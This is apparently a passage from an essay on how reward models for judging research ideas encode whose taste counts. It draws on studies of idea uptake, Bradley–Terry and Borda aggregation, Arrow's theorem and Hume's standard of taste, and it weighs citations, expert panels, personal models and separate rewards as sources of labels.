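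How well an idea is received can also depend on who proposes it. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They looked for pairs of scientific concepts that a thesis was the first to connect, such as HIV and monkeys, and counted how often later work made the same connection. Women and nonwhite students introduced more new connections than men and white students, but other researchers took up each of their connections less often.

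Some of those connections may have been less useful. Part of the difference for women arose because they linked more distant concepts, which other researchers adopt less often regardless of who proposes them. Hofstra and colleagues also had to infer gender and race from names, and they found no clear relationship between uptake and how common a student's race was in the discipline. But usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the differences in students' careers. Among students whose work had similar novelty and uptake, the odds of becoming research faculty were 25% lower for those from racial groups less common in their discipline and about 5% lower for those of the less common gender.

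People who leave research don't become referees, editors or paid raters, so they have less influence on the next set of labels. In an interview with Blei for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Hofstra said the majority has more say over which innovations count as useful. Removing authors' names from the training data wouldn't fully solve this, because groups may also favor different topics. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (2026) offers tentative evidence that the topics that attract more diverse teams are not the more highly cited ones.

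Some good ideas never enter the record because nobody dares to pursue them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while the number of papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. Much of this work came from outsiders who drew on different literature, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited.

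Outsiders probably stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, rather than because the stars controlled grants or journals. Some subfields stayed hard to enter even after the star's death, especially where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. The study covers only the life sciences and judges the newcomers' success partly by citations, but it reveals a gap in the data that a reward model learns from. The outsiders' papers didn't exist before the star's death, so no training pair from before then could show that they were worth writing.

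### Averaging is a choice

Even with unbiased raters, a developer has to combine different preferences into one reward. Suppose 100 raters compare three proposals: the risky theory (A), the safe survey (B) and a replication of an old experiment (C). Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Raters who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
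| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of raters prefer proposal A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. If every pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes each proposal's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so with equally frequent pairs the proposal with the highest win rate gets the highest score. The scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

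The Borda count, a voting method, gives the same ranking. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, so B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda count whenever raters' choices depend on information the model isn't given, such as their priorities.

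Choosing either A or B is defensible. Most raters rank A first, but 40% of all raters rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. A laboratory with money for one project might prefer B because everyone finds it acceptable, but choosing this way every time would systematically disadvantage ideas that divide opinion.

The result also depends on which other proposals are included and how often raters see each pair. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. With C included, A still comes first if raters see the pair A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A developer can therefore change the ranking by changing the sampling, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

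The design of the reward model also affects whose taste counts, though few people would think of it as that kind of decision. If a judge that compares proposals without scoring them, like Tong and colleagues', learned from these 100 raters and always picked the majority's favorite, it would choose A over both rivals, and A would win the tournament that sets the policy's rewards. A model that scored each proposal separately would make B the winner.

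Later work has looked for better ways to combine preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an item's features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one item above another even if every rater prefers the second. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses no scores and instead looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the example, that policy would always propose A.

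The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a single ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A laboratory can still choose a method that suits its purpose, but it should do so deliberately.

### The case for a community verdict

Some people judge better than others, which is one reason to want a single ranking. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that the standard comes from the joint verdict of judges with good sense, sensitivity, practice, wide experience and freedom from prejudice. On his account, good judges detect something real, even when the majority can't. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty,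 they find a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

Citations can reasonably be taken to represent such judges. Most people who cite a paper know its subject, and many cite it because they used it in their own research, which is a more serious commitment than rating a proposal after reading it for six minutes. Thousands of researchers take part, so a small committee can't easily control the outcome, and their verdict can change as evidence accumulates. Tong and colleagues also cite Immanuel Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense, in which a person considers how others would judge.

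But citations don't select for Hume's qualities. A careful reader's citation counts the same as one copied from another paper's reference list. Hume also relied on time to remove the effects of fashion and prejudice. His example was Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. By contrast, some papers in Tong and colleagues' test were only seven months old.

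Hume also accepted that people can differ in taste without either being mistaken. A young reader may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus, and Hume saw no standard that could decide between them. If the choice between the theory and the survey is similar, there is no single community verdict for a reward model to learn. Hume's argument supports training a single reward on the common judgement of informed people when they disagree because some of them are mistaken, but supports it much less when they disagree because they want different things.

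### Panels, personal models and separate rewards

An advantage of an expert panel is that its organizers can choose the members and ask them for reasons. A funder that worries about neglected ideas can appoint people who work on them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about their limits and showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. Neither is possible with citations, because nobody can brief all the researchers in a field before they decide what to cite.

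Whoever chooses the panel's members also has a lot of power. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the scores of the closest experts instead of all the assigned evaluators, the average proposal moved by about 32 places. A supporter on the panel might protect a minority programme, but if the panel averages its scores, the other members can easily outweigh that person every time.

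A researcher who believes in an unpopular theory can train a personal reward model on their own choices and use it without convincing anyone else. This fits Kuhn's view that science needs people who will develop an idea before the evidence is conclusive. But a new user's model starts with preferences that aren't based on the user's choices, and a few personal comparisons may not override them. Researchers with unusual tastes have the most to correct. Having a personal model also doesn't provide money for experiments, so it protects a minority programme only if the programme's supporters have their own resources.

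A laboratory could instead keep several rewards and divide its budget among them. Suppose it can fund ten projects and faces the same choice between A, B and C each time. A single Bradley–Terry reward would fund ten surveys, and majority rule would fund ten theories. If each of the two groups trained its own reward model and received a budget proportional to its size, they would fund six theories and four surveys. With proportional budgets, a programme that 10% of researchers rank first and everyone else ranks last would get one project, whereas it would get none under Bradley–Terry or majority rule.

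Separate rewards would also help prevent training from eliminating a whole kind of research just because one model scores it slightly lower. But they would protect bad minority programmes as well as good ones. Someone must also decide which groups count and how large they are. If every group received the same budget regardless of size, a group could get more money by splitting in two.

To separate different tastes, a developer needs data that show who made each choice. The data should preferably include repeated choices by the same people, to distinguish committed groups from undecided individuals. Fan and colleagues point to existing methods that preserve individual raters' disagreements instead of merging them into a consensus. Citation data could support a similar approach, because each citing paper names its authors. A developer could separately count citations from theorists and experimenters,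 or from inside and outside a field.

Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each item instead of a single number, so an answer that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range. They used the low end of the range to make a chatbot more cautious about harmful requests. A laboratory looking for unusual research could instead use the high end, which would favor ideas with a few enthusiastic supporters. It would still have to run the experiment to find out whether those supporters had noticed something real.

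### Who can change the reward?

Any of these rewards will need correcting as fields change, and some are much easier to challenge than others.

| Source of labels | What outsiders can examine | How the labels can change |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Citation counts and Tong and colleagues' code | Researchers cite different work, which can take years |
| Journal tiers | Gong and colleagues' lists of journals | Anyone can draw up another list and train a new model |
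| TASTE | The instructions, and the ratings if a safety researcher asks for them | Someone recruits other raters or changes the instructions |
| Language models | The prompts and the models' answers | The user rewrites the prompt or the developer retrains the model |
| One researcher's choices | Whatever the researcher shares | The researcher makes new choices |

Journal tiers are among the easiest of these sources to contest, even though they may seem the most elitist. A sociologist who studies tourism could move the tourism journal on Gong and colleagues' list from the bottom tier to the top, retrain a small model and see which ideas score higher. Someone who objects to a citation-based reward has no comparable list to edit. Training one of their cheaper models cost Gong and colleagues about $10 per field, but a critic would also have to assemble a few thousand training pitches.

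Retraining on recent citations would let the whole community update the reward, but this works less well if AI systems write many of the papers. Suppose human authors divide their citations equally between theories and surveys, while an AI system trained to prefer surveys writes half of all papers and gives surveys 80% of its citations. Surveys would then receive 65% of all citations, and the next reward model would learn a preference that came partly from the previous model. Developers could reduce this effect by counting only citations that people chose, if they could still identify them.

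Someone who can train a rival model may still have no say in which model a laboratory uses. The sociologist's model might identify excellent projects, but they will happen only if someone funds them.
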